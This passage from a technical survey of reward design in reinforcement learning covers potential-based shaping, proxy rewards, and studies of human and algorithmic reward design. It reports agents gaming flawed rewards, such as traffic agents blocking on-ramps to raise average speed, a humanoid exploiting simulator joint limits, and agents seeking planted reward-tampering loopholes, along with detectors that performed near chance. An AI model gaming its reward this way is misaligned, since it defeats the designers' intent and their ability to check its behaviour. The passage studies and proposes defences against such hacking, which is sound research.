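Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term approaches zero as the episode gets longer, provided the potential stays bounded, and is exactly zero if the designer gives every final state a potential of zero. The second term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the episode started, so it shifts every behaviour's return from that start by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. As Klassen notes, this holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original one.

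Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. A designer who prefers a different form therefore has to know something about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result to all reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

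The brick-stacking reward of Popov and colleagues was not potential-based, since it gave the arm at least 0.25 for every step in which it held the brick up. If the reward had instead come from a potential of 0 before the lift and 0.25 after it, with γ = 0.99, the arm would have received about 0.25 once, when it lifted the brick, and then −0.0025 for each step of holding it. The arm would therefore no longer gain by holding the brick for the rest of the episode.

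The condition on final states also explains why a survival bonus affects behaviour so strongly. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every step's reward is the same as using the potential Φ = c/(γ − 1) everywhere. The constant therefore does not change the best behaviour in a task that never ends early, such as Half Cheetah. For the humanoid's bonus of 5 and γ = 0.99, the potential is −500. It would have to become zero when the humanoid falls, so a potential-based version would add a reward of 500 at the fall, exactly offsetting the bonuses lost afterwards. The actual reward does not include this 500, so, ignoring the time limit, a survival bonus of 5 is equivalent to a single penalty of 500 for falling.

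### What the shaping theorem leaves open

Potential-based shaping preserves the task reward's ranking of behaviours, including any mistakes in it. In CoastRunners, the game's score ranked circling in the lagoon above finishing the race. Adding a potential for progress around the course would not have changed that ranking.

The theorem also does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tested an agent that had to cross a 25-by-25 grid and kept a table of estimated returns for every move from every square. They gave it the best potential a designer could offer, the true value of each square under perfect play. Under this potential, a correct move earns a shaped reward of exactly zero and a wrong move earns less. The agent learned the route quickly when all its estimates started at 0, but failed to learn it within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or at −1. When the estimates start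 at 1, every untried move looks better than the correct move the agent has just tried. When they start at −1, a wrong move that the agent happens to try early can look better than any move it has not tried.

Discounting causes another difficulty when potentials vary smoothly. A small improvement δ earns a negative shaping reward whenever δ < Φ(s)·(1 − γ)/γ. Suppose the humanoid's potential is the distance it has walked in metres, and γ = 0.99. At 10 metres, a step that carries it 1.8 centimetres further earns 0.99 × 10.018 − 10 = −0.082. Steps of this size are penalised from about 1.8 metres onwards. The shaping rewards still cancel over the episode, as the theorem requires, but the learner is penalised for progress at the moment it acts, which is when shaping was supposed to help.

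Müller and Kudenko correct for such mismatches by adding a constant to the potential, but in one test the correction caused a new failure. On a grid where every move gave a reward of −1, the shifted potential was strongly negative everywhere except at endings, where it had to be zero. Any ending therefore gave a large shaping reward, including the cut-off at 250 steps. Some runs learned the route very quickly, but others kept returning to the square where an earlier episode had been cut off. The optimal policy was the same in both cases, and with unlimited practice the stuck runs would eventually have found the goal.

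In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared the two forms of shaping on a simulated MIT Humanoid that had to run at commanded speeds. They first tuned a baseline reward for following the commands smoothly. They then added three shaping terms, for an upright torso, a height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical legs, either as direct rewards at every step or as potentials, and trained ten policies with each version.

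The potentials made learning only marginally faster, but they were much easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times it, the potential versions kept working across most of the range, while large direct rewards produced policies that satisfied the shaping terms at the expense of running. The direct reward for an upright torso did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The direct height reward also held the robot at an average of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height the researchers had picked by hand, whereas with the potential it ran at 0.639 metres.

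Policies trained on the baseline reward alone ran with their legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. In theory, potential-based shaping cannot change the best behaviour, so the correction suggests that the inward legs came from the search for a good policy. Jeon and colleagues suspect that the stance prevented falls early in training and then persisted.

The comparison is slightly flawed because Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the discount in the shaping formula and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead. Without the discount, the shaping terms no longer cancel completely in the discounted sum. Apart from the starting term, they leave (1 − γ) times the direct reward, which is a hundredth of its full strength at their discount factor of 0.99. This remainder probably matters little for the conclusion, and its small size may be why the weights had so little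 influence on the final behaviour.

### When a designer can safely optimise a proxy

Shaping theory assumes that the task reward is correct. A separate line of work assumes that the designer has a true reward in mind but cannot write it down, and so uses an incorrect one, called a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the two rewards hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

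Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where the true reward is 1 for each room. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, meaning that a choice with a higher proxy reward never has a lower true reward. Leaving out the kitchen can lower the true reward by at most 1, and any gain in the proxy is at least that large. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way round. A proxy that gives all three rooms equal weight is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two together.

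The safe cases disappear once the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, and another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy that omits the kitchen gives the first policy 0.6 and the second 0.5, but the true reward gives them 0.6 and 1.5. Randomising can make the difference in proxy reward between two policies arbitrarily small, so whatever the proxy omits can outweigh it.

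Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A proxy is unhackable if raising its return never lowers the true return. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, this holds only if the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. A return is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, and the rewards are the weights. Because random policies can be adjusted by any small amount, some small change will raise one sum and lower the other in all remaining cases. The result still holds when only policies with nearly the best proxy return are considered, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. For any finite list of policies that behave differently, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

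Skalse and colleagues concede that this definition is demanding. A proxy is hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, however slight the difference and however unlikely training is to find them. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts a behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return as a failure, though training on the proxy would hardly ever produce a complicated behaviour of that sort. They stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee against hacking, but it doesn't determine how much true return would be lost by training on a given proxy.

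Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replaced the guarantee over all policies with a comparison to one base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy qualifies if it correlates positively with the true reward (r > 0) in the situations that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and proves that the rewards its method repairs are not hackable in this sense.

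Laidlaw and colleagues used a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is shorter total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. The trained cars, however, blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so the correlation in ordinary traffic was no evidence that higher average speed would still mean shorter commutes when cars blocked the ramps.

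Laidlaw and colleagues derived a lower bound on the true improvement:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

Both improvements are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward. χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does what the base policy rarely did. Suppose r = 0.8 and the new policy spends half its time on something that takes up 1% of the base policy's time. Then χ² is about 24, and the proxy has to improve by about 3 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true gain. The bound applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

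The bound is a reason to train on the proxy while penalising χ². A more common method only keeps the policy's actions in each state close to those of the base policy, which can fail when small differences accumulate. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, giving slightly less insulin each time led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The table gives median true returns over five training runs, in thousands (higher is better).

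| Training | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, actions kept close to the base | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, visits kept close to the base | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

These figures use the best penalty weight for each method. The researchers could pick that weight because they knew the true reward, which designers don't know in practice. Still, limiting visits worked over a wider range of weights than limiting actions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition and trains the policy against the worst case among rewards sufficiently correlated with the proxy.

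The flipped brick shows that a high correlation can guarantee little in robotics. As long as a brick stays upright, the height of its bottom face perfectly measures how high the arm has lifted it, so the correlation is 1 for a base policy that only grasps normally. That policy never turns the brick over, so the bound guarantees nothing about policies that do. A robot that learns to walk from scratch has a more basic problem, because its only available base policy falls over.

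A designer can also limit how far a policy is trained on the proxy. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that the true return commonly rises at first and then falls as training on a proxy continues. The paper treats rewards as directions and measures the proxy's error as the angle between it and the true reward. Training changes how often the policy visits each state and action, and these changes also have a direction. If the proxy is within 30 degrees of the true reward, a change within 60 degrees of the proxy cannot lower the true return. Such changes are available early in training, but later the limits of what the body can do leave only changes at wider angles, and a cautious designer stops there. If the proxy was better than the designer feared, stopping there gives up true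 return that further training would have gained.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related pair of results in a general model of agents. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy does worse than one that ignores it. Yet for any amount of information, however small, some proxy improves on the starting level if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The second result proves only that such a proxy exists, without identifying it or specifying how limited the agent must be.

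### Neural-network policies in continuous spaces

Most of these theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, but the humanoid's 348 observations and 17 torques are real numbers. The cancelling sum behind potential-based shaping does not depend on that assumption, because it works for any sequence of states. But algorithms rarely add up rewards over whole episodes. Jeon and colleagues updated their policy after every 24 steps and used a second network to estimate the remaining return. With γ = 0.99, a fully discounted potential would leave 0.99²⁴, or 79%, of its final value uncancelled after 24 steps. Until the second network learns to cancel this remainder, the shaping affects which actions look good.

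The impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues applies less directly to neural networks with continuous states. It assumes that the available policies fill some region of the space of all policies, but a network with a fixed number of parameters covers only a thin slice of that space. The theory is incomplete for such thin sets, and the paper gives one example that allows a safe proxy and another that does not. A simpler argument suggests that networks are no safer. Training changes the parameters in small steps, and wherever the direction of steepest improvement differs between the proxy and the true reward, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. These directions differ almost everywhere for two rewards that weigh speed and effort differently, so the pair is hackable in the strict sense, though the loss in true return may be tiny.

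Results about optimal policies also apply only if training finds those policies. Training often produces a worse policy, which can hide a fault in the reward until someone uses a better algorithm. Skalse and colleagues cite a Half Cheetah agent that learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier policies that it broke the simulator. Earlier searches had missed the cartwheel, although it was possible under the same reward.

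The χ² penalty can't be computed by counting state visits, because a body in a continuous space almost never returns to exactly the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a separate network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and compute the penalty from its output. But this network has the fewest base-policy samples to learn from in the unusual situations where a proxy is most likely to fail.

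## Experiments that change the reward or the terrain

Case reports rarely show what would have happened under a slightly different reward. Researchers can find out in a simulator by repeating the training with one reward coefficient changed. They can also keep the reward fixed and change the terrain.

### One bonus, three algorithms

Reda and colleagues trained a two-legged walker in PyBullet, a free physics simulator, with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step and the rest of the reward unchanged. The walker moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. They trained it ten times at each setting, using the same ten random seeds, and tested every policy without the bonus so that the scores were comparable.

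The simulator's default bonus of 1 gave by far the best scores. With no bonus, the walker fell forward instead of learning a basic gait. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step. As the earlier survival-bonus calculation suggests, the search probably stalled at balancing even though walking would have earned more. Reda and colleagues caution that they used simple bodies and only one learning algorithm, TD3. This algorithm trains a second network to estimate the return of each action and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

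The form of the actions also affects how easily the search stalls. Standing was easier to learn when the policy set target angles instead of torques, because one constant set of angles holds the body up and earns the bonus. This affected the walker more than the other bodies. Reda and colleagues got around the problem by first training the walker for 180,000 steps from a wider range of starting poses.

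In *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019) trained the same walker and four other PyBullet bodies with two further algorithms, PPO and OpenAI-ES. PPO is a policy gradient method. OpenAI-ES is an evolutionary strategy, which tries many randomly altered copies of the policy network and moves the network's parameters towards those of the copies that scored well. Each combination of body, algorithm and reward had ten runs of 50 million steps.

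PyBullet's own reward adds up six terms: speed towards a destination, a survival bonus, and penalties for electricity use, large actions, joints at their limits and falling. With this reward, OpenAI-ES earned higher returns than PPO on every body except the humanoid, but the robots trained with PPO were much better at walking to the destination. Most of the evolved robots learned to hold a posture without moving, which earned the survival bonus and avoided the penalties. The evolved humanoid moved on the spot to delay falling.

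Pagliuca and colleagues then wrote new rewards for OpenAI-ES. Rewarding speed alone was enough for the walker and the one-legged hopper. The half cheetah also needed a penalty of 0.1 for each joint at its limit, and the ant needed a survival bonus of 0.01 and a small penalty for large actions as well. The humanoid needed six terms, partly because it had learned to exploit the simulator. It pushed its joints past their limits for several steps and then reversed its motors, so the simulator's correcting torque added to the motors' own and threw the body towards the destination.

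With these rewards, OpenAI-ES learned to walk well in most or all runs. PPO did much worse than before on every body except the humanoid. Its training became unstable on the half cheetah and the ant, and it never improved on the hopper and the walker. The table shows the results for the walker.

| Algorithm | Survival bonus | Penalties | What the walker did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | Kept | Fell forward | Reda and colleagues |
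| TD3 | 1 | Kept | Walked | Reda and colleagues |
| TD3 | 5 | Kept | Balanced without stepping | Reda and colleagues |
| PPO | 1 | Kept | Walked | Pagliuca and colleagues |
| PPO | 0 | Removed | Never started to improve | Pagliuca and colleagues |
| OpenAI-ES | 1 | Kept | Stood still in most runs | Pagliuca and colleagues |
| OpenAI-ES | 0 | Removed | Walked | Pagliuca and colleagues |

Pagliuca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from randomness in the actions. PPO explores by choosing its actions partly at random, which makes it hard to hold still and forces the policy to learn balance before it can walk. OpenAI-ES alters the network's parameters between trials and adds almost no noise to the actions, so it can settle into a still pose or learn to walk directly. The TD3 results fit this explanation, since TD3 also adds noise to its actions during training, but neither team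 tested it by changing the noise alone. The comparison somewhat favours OpenAI-ES, because the researchers revised the new rewards after seeing how OpenAI-ES failed and ran PPO with default settings. Still, a bonus of 1 helped one algorithm and stalled another on the same body, so a reward that works in a published paper may fail when a designer switches algorithms.

### Searching for the right penalties

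Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) write in *Rewarded soups* that the weight on the control cost is challenging to set. They trained two networks to move a simulated humanoid quickly, one with this weight (α) at 0, which they call risky, and one with α at 1, which they call cautious. They then averaged the two networks' parameters in different proportions. The averaged networks gave a range of compromises between speed and effort, and were only slightly worse than a network trained directly at α = 0.5.

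A designer can therefore choose α after training, by watching the results. Both networks must start from the same pretrained network, because averaging usually fails for networks trained separately from scratch. The method also needs one training run for each reward the designer wants to blend.

Choosing weights by trial and error becomes much harder with several penalties. Roy, Girgis and colleagues measured this in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The experiment also appears in Roy's doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A video-game character had to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and have energy left 99% of the time. The reward included a penalty for every step on which the character broke a requirement.

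The researchers tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. For each combination, they trained one agent for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

| Requirements | Combinations tried | Agents that met them and also did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Those with penalties from 0.1 to 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

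If the success rate for two requirements had held for three, about 14 of the 343 agents would have succeeded. The decline has other causes besides the number of requirements. Looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal, and all seven agents in the first search looked at it often enough, whereas the lava lies in the way. Because each combination of penalties was tested with only one agent, an unlucky run could also hide a good combination. A better one might also lie between the values tried.

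As an alternative, Roy and colleagues let the designer state how often each event may happen and let the algorithm find the weights. If J is how often the agent breaks a requirement and d is how often it may, the algorithm repeatedly updates the weight λ by

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J − d))

where η is a small step size. The weight grows while the agent breaks the requirement too often and shrinks once it complies. In practice, the researchers also rescaled the weights to keep any one of them from growing without limit.

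With five requirements, this method first produced an agent that met all of them but ignored the goal. The researchers then added a sixth requirement, that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes. Agents trained with all six, using five seeds and 10 million steps each, met the requirements and reached the goal. They learned fastest when the weight of the sixth requirement also multiplied the reward for progress, which gave them frequent feedback. On a larger map, an agent trained for up to 50 million steps met four requirements, including the three from the grid search.

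These successes suggest that the 343 failures came from the choice of fixed penalties rather than from incompatible requirements. The failed search also used about a billion simulated steps, a hundred times as many as a single 10-million-step run. But the designer still has to list every event that matters, and the algorithm assigns no weight to bad behaviour missing from the list.

Rewards can also change by accident, as with the two bugs in the Farama Foundation's humanoid task. One bug gave the humanoid a survival bonus after a fall, which added at most 5 per episode because a fall ends the episode. The other kept the contact cost at zero, which removed a whole term from the reward. Humanoids trained on versions 4 and 5 therefore had different objectives, so a difference in their scores does not necessarily mean that one learning algorithm is better.

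### Flawed rewards and stronger agents

A flaw in a reward may do no harm while an agent is too weak to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by writing nine flawed rewards for four simulators. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the intended one. Their main measure of an agent's strength was the size of its neural networks, which they varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the simulator.

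Two of the four simulators have continuous actions. The agent sets the acceleration of automated cars in traffic in one, and the insulin dose of a patient with diabetes in the other. The other two simulators have a fixed list of actions, with three for an agent that sets social-distancing rules in a COVID epidemic and eighteen for one that plays the Atari game Riverraid. None involves a walking or grasping robot.

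| Simulator | Actions | Flawed rewards | Intended reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Continuous | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Glucose | Continuous | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| COVID | Discrete | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | Discrete | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The flaws caused harm in four of the five continuous cases and one of the four discrete ones. The researchers chose the flaws by hand, and nine cases are too few to conclude that continuous control is more vulnerable.

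In one of the traffic cases, the reward is based on average speed instead of short commutes, the flaw that Laidlaw and colleagues later studied. Agents with small networks let the automated cars join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Only agents with larger networks blocked the ramp. A designer who tested this reward with a small network would have seen sensible driving and had little warning that a larger network would lead to a blocked ramp.

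More precise control had a similar effect. Pan and colleagues rounded the cars' accelerations to coarser or finer steps, keeping the network the same size. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the intended reward fell. Longer training also lowered the intended reward in Riverraid, although larger networks had not. The intended reward rose at first and then fell under a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement.

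Whether the glucose result counts as a failure depends on the intended goal. The proxy reward was based on the patient's health risk, and the intended reward was based on the cost of treatment, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive. Many designers would accept that result, so it is weaker evidence of harm than the blocked ramp.

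A natural safeguard is to check that the proxy and intended rewards are correlated. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reports this correlation over 30 episodes for policies from the first 1% of training and for those with the highest proxy reward. It was lower for the later policies but still clearly positive in most cases, even where the intended reward had dropped. Of the four cases tested, the correlation was negative only when average speed replaced commuting time in the reward.

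The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector scored close to chance on at least one task. One that averaged the differences in actions over time scored 52.7% on the blocked-ramp reward, where guessing would score 50%.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) studies reward hacking in simulated bodies by adding loopholes to three standard Gymnasium tasks. Each loophole imitates reward tampering or a faulty sensor, and the researchers excluded the extra reward it gives from their measure of true performance.

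| Task | What triggers the extra reward | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | The arm's tip stays in a small hidden region for 15 steps in a row | 50, once |
| Ant | Speed above 3.5 and total contact force above 400 | 10 times the contact force, per step |
| Half Cheetah | Speed above 6 and front tip below a height of −0.23 | 1 per millimetre below zero, per step |

In ten runs per task, ordinary TD3 learned to pursue the extra reward. The arm typically found the hidden region when its randomly placed target was there, because reaching the target then meant holding still in the right place. The ant had lower true performance than ants trained without the loophole. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that seeking hard impacts prevented it from learning a stable gait.

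Random movements rarely trigger any of the planted rewards. The ant and the half cheetah have to learn to run fast first, so a designer who inspected the reward early in training would probably find nothing wrong. But the planted reward is at least 4,000 per step for the ant and at least 230 for the half cheetah, while the normal reward for speed is in single figures at the speeds that trigger it. The experiment therefore shows that a competent agent can find and learn to exploit a hidden flaw, but not how large an accidental flaw has to be before it matters.

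Opryshko and colleagues' defence looks for experiences whose reward differs from what the agent has learned to expect. For each one, it trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It discards the experience if learning from it makes the agent's behaviour worse by the agent's current estimates. On all three bodies, true performance came close to that of agents trained on the correct reward, though training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

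A simpler method did about as well on these bodies. It fitted a reward model to data from random movements, froze it, and trained the agent on its predictions. In one run, however, the ant exploited errors in the frozen model. Both methods benefit because the loopholes rarely appear in the early data. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the misleading points were part of the ordinary score, and Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that their filter would not reject a behaviour the agent has already learned to value.

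### The same reward on harder terrain

Heess and colleagues kept a simple reward for forward progress and varied the terrain instead. They suspected that sensitivity to the reward is partly a kind of overfitting. On flat ground, many odd gaits get nearly as much reward as a good one, but obstacles should widen the difference. Obstacles of different heights should also make learning easier, since the agent can master low ones before high ones.

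The researchers trained a planar walker with six motorised joints, a four-legged body with eight and a humanoid with 21. For every episode, a program generated a new course from hurdles, gaps, ramps, walls to walk around, and platforms to climb on or duck under. The policy received the body's joint angles and speeds, along with measurements of the nearby ground. The walker, for example, had 50 height readings from 2 metres behind it to 8 metres in front.

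The walker learned to jump over gaps and over hurdles nearly as tall as itself, and to crouch under platforms, with similar results across seeds. The reward had no term for jumping, and it slightly discouraged crouching. For the walker, it was

r = 10·v + 0.5·n − |h − 1.2| − 10·[h < 0.3] − 0.1·‖u‖²

where v is forward speed, n measures how upright the torso is, h is the height of the torso above the feet and u is the vector of torques. The bracket equals 1 when h is below 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Lowering the torso from 1.2 to 0.8 costs 0.4 per step, which an extra 0.04 metres per second of speed repays. A walker stuck in front of a platform has no forward speed at all, so ducking under it is well worth the cost.

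The four-legged body learned to jump over gaps and to turn left and right around walls, although the speed reward counted only forward movement. On courses with mixed obstacles, it climbed over some and walked around others. It had more trouble on uneven ground because its legs were short compared with the bumps.

None of this required a separate reward for each skill, but someone had to design the courses. A platform leads the agent to crouch much as a crouching reward would, except that the agent can choose how to do it. Heess and colleagues did not test rewards tailored to particular obstacles, so the experiments cannot show whether such rewards would have produced better movement on the same courses.

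One experiment changed only the order of the hurdles. Some courses mixed low and high hurdles at random, and others had hurdles that gradually grew taller along the track. The walker trained on the gradual courses improved faster on both the low-hurdle and the high-hurdle test courses. Heess and colleagues explain that a walker has to clear some obstacles by chance before it can learn from them, and it almost never clears a tall hurdle by chance. Low hurdles at the start of the track therefore give the walker some of the help that a shaping reward would.

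Heess and colleagues also tested whether training on hurdles helps in other conditions. They trained walkers and four-legged bodies on either flat ground or hurdles, then changed the friction, motor strength or slope, or scattered rubble on the ground. The policies trained on hurdles tended to perform better, clearly so in some tests. Both this comparison and the one on hurdle order used representative policies instead of averages over many seeds, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

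Reda and colleagues found a similar benefit from varying a walker's starting pose, with ten runs per setting. The walker normally starts each episode with its joints close to a fixed pose. Policies trained that way earned an average return of 2,459 from the usual starts, but only 644 when the starting angles covered 30% of each joint's range. Policies trained on the wider starts earned 2,359 from them, so some variety made the walker much more robust with little loss of return. Too much variety made the task hard to learn. When the angles covered the whole range, policies trained on those starts earned only 585, compared with 10 for policies trained on the usual starts.

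Varied terrain helped the humanoid less. Heess and colleagues obtained several good policies for each type of course, and these worked moderately well with see-saws and random pushes that were absent from training. But the results still depended on the learning algorithm, the method of exploration, the reward, the rule for ending an episode and the network's initial parameters. The team tried two ending rules, one triggered when the head came within 0.9 metres of the feet and the other when it came within 1.1 metres of the ground. A humanoid bending over a tall hurdle might trigger one rule but not the other.

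Even with identical settings, different seeds produced very different humanoid gaits, some of them comical. Some of the odd gaits came with slower learning or lower returns, which suggests local optima. Others had returns as high as the natural-looking ones, so neither the reward nor the terrain favored a normal walk.

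## How people and language models write rewards

A designer who sees a humanoid flail its way forward usually changes the reward and trains again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox and colleagues, 2023) found the same practice in every publication on self-driving agents that it reviewed.

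Knox and colleagues also ran eight sanity checks on the driving rewards and found that nearly all of the rewards had flaws. One check is whether a completed trip earns more than staying parked, and staying parked more than a crash. A reward can fail this check even if each term looks sensible. For example, suppose a car receives 1 for each metre of progress and −100 for a crash. Driving 150 metres and then crashing earns 50, which is more than the 0 earned by staying parked.

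### Thirty experts and a gridworld

Booth and colleagues studied reward design in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Food is in one corner and water in another, with walls between some squares. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task is to be hungry for as few of them as possible. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

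The researchers first tested 5,196 such rewards by computer, leaving out those that obviously favoured drinking all day. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the return from every action in every state, and ranked the rewards by the number of steps the agents spent without hunger throughout training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the estimates, and ranked the rewards again. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

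One reward gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on this reward averaged about 94,000 of 400,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues took 107 rewards that experts had written and trained agents on each with four algorithms. Agreement between the algorithms' rankings of the rewards ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, though chance probably lowers these figures somewhat because there were only ten runs per reward. In the most striking case, one reward gave 232,055 steps without hunger under the algorithm DDQN and 107 under A2C. Chance inflated this difference, but in 30 further runs the averages still differed ninefold, at about 139,000 and 15,000.

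In the human part of the study, 30 people each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. More than half were PhD students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Although any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain task measure (1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise), 97% of the participants added shaping.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that did not encode the task. Booth and colleagues computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as well on the task as the best possible behaviour. Twenty-five rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

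Booth and colleagues also found that of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted it, meaning that they had fitted it too closely to the algorithm and settings they were using. The researchers counted a reward as overfitted if one the participant had discarded did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is strict because the submitted reward had to compare well with the discarded ones under all three.

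### Scoring each state by itself

Most participants (83%) set the four numbers by judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add the rewards up. The table shows two of the submitted rewards next to the task measure.

| State | Task measure | Participant 25 | Participant 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
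| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Participant 25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that quenching thirst mattered more than eating. This is a defensible ranking of individual moments, but under the resulting reward the best behaviour is to keep drinking and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.3 per step. In the smaller of the two grids Booth and colleagues used, the walk to the food can take nine steps. If the agent stays free of thirst on the way, it earns 2.7 for the walk, about 10 for the ten steps it can expect to eat, and −9 for the thirsty walk back. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

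Participant 23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state. It worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners. It failed when they were in opposite corners, because the longer walk meant the agent could earn more total reward by staying at the water.

The humanoid's survival bonus carries the same risk because it looks right as a score for a single moment. A designer who scores moments one by one is likely to miss that risk in a simulator too, where a reward has more terms and the best behaviour is much harder to work out.

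The percentages don't carry over to physics-based agents. Booth and colleagues tested a single gridworld and gave participants one hour, whereas a robotics team may spend weeks watching its robot. They also judged each reward by its optimal behaviour, which they could compute exactly because the grid was small. Training a walking robot may never reach the optimum of a faulty reward, or may fail even when the reward is valid. Shaping was unnecessary in the gridworld but is often necessary for tasks such as brick stacking. The overfitting finding has firmer support in physics-based tasks, since the PyBullet walker also needed different rewards for different algorithms.

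Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one to train the agent. The designer can then adjust the training reward as a setting of the learning algorithm while keeping the measure of success fixed, but this requires a measure of success that the designer can write down.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the assumption that the written reward is probably wrong. Their method treats it as evidence about the reward the designer had in mind. They assume that the designer tried the reward in some training environments and chose one that worked well there:

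P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in training)

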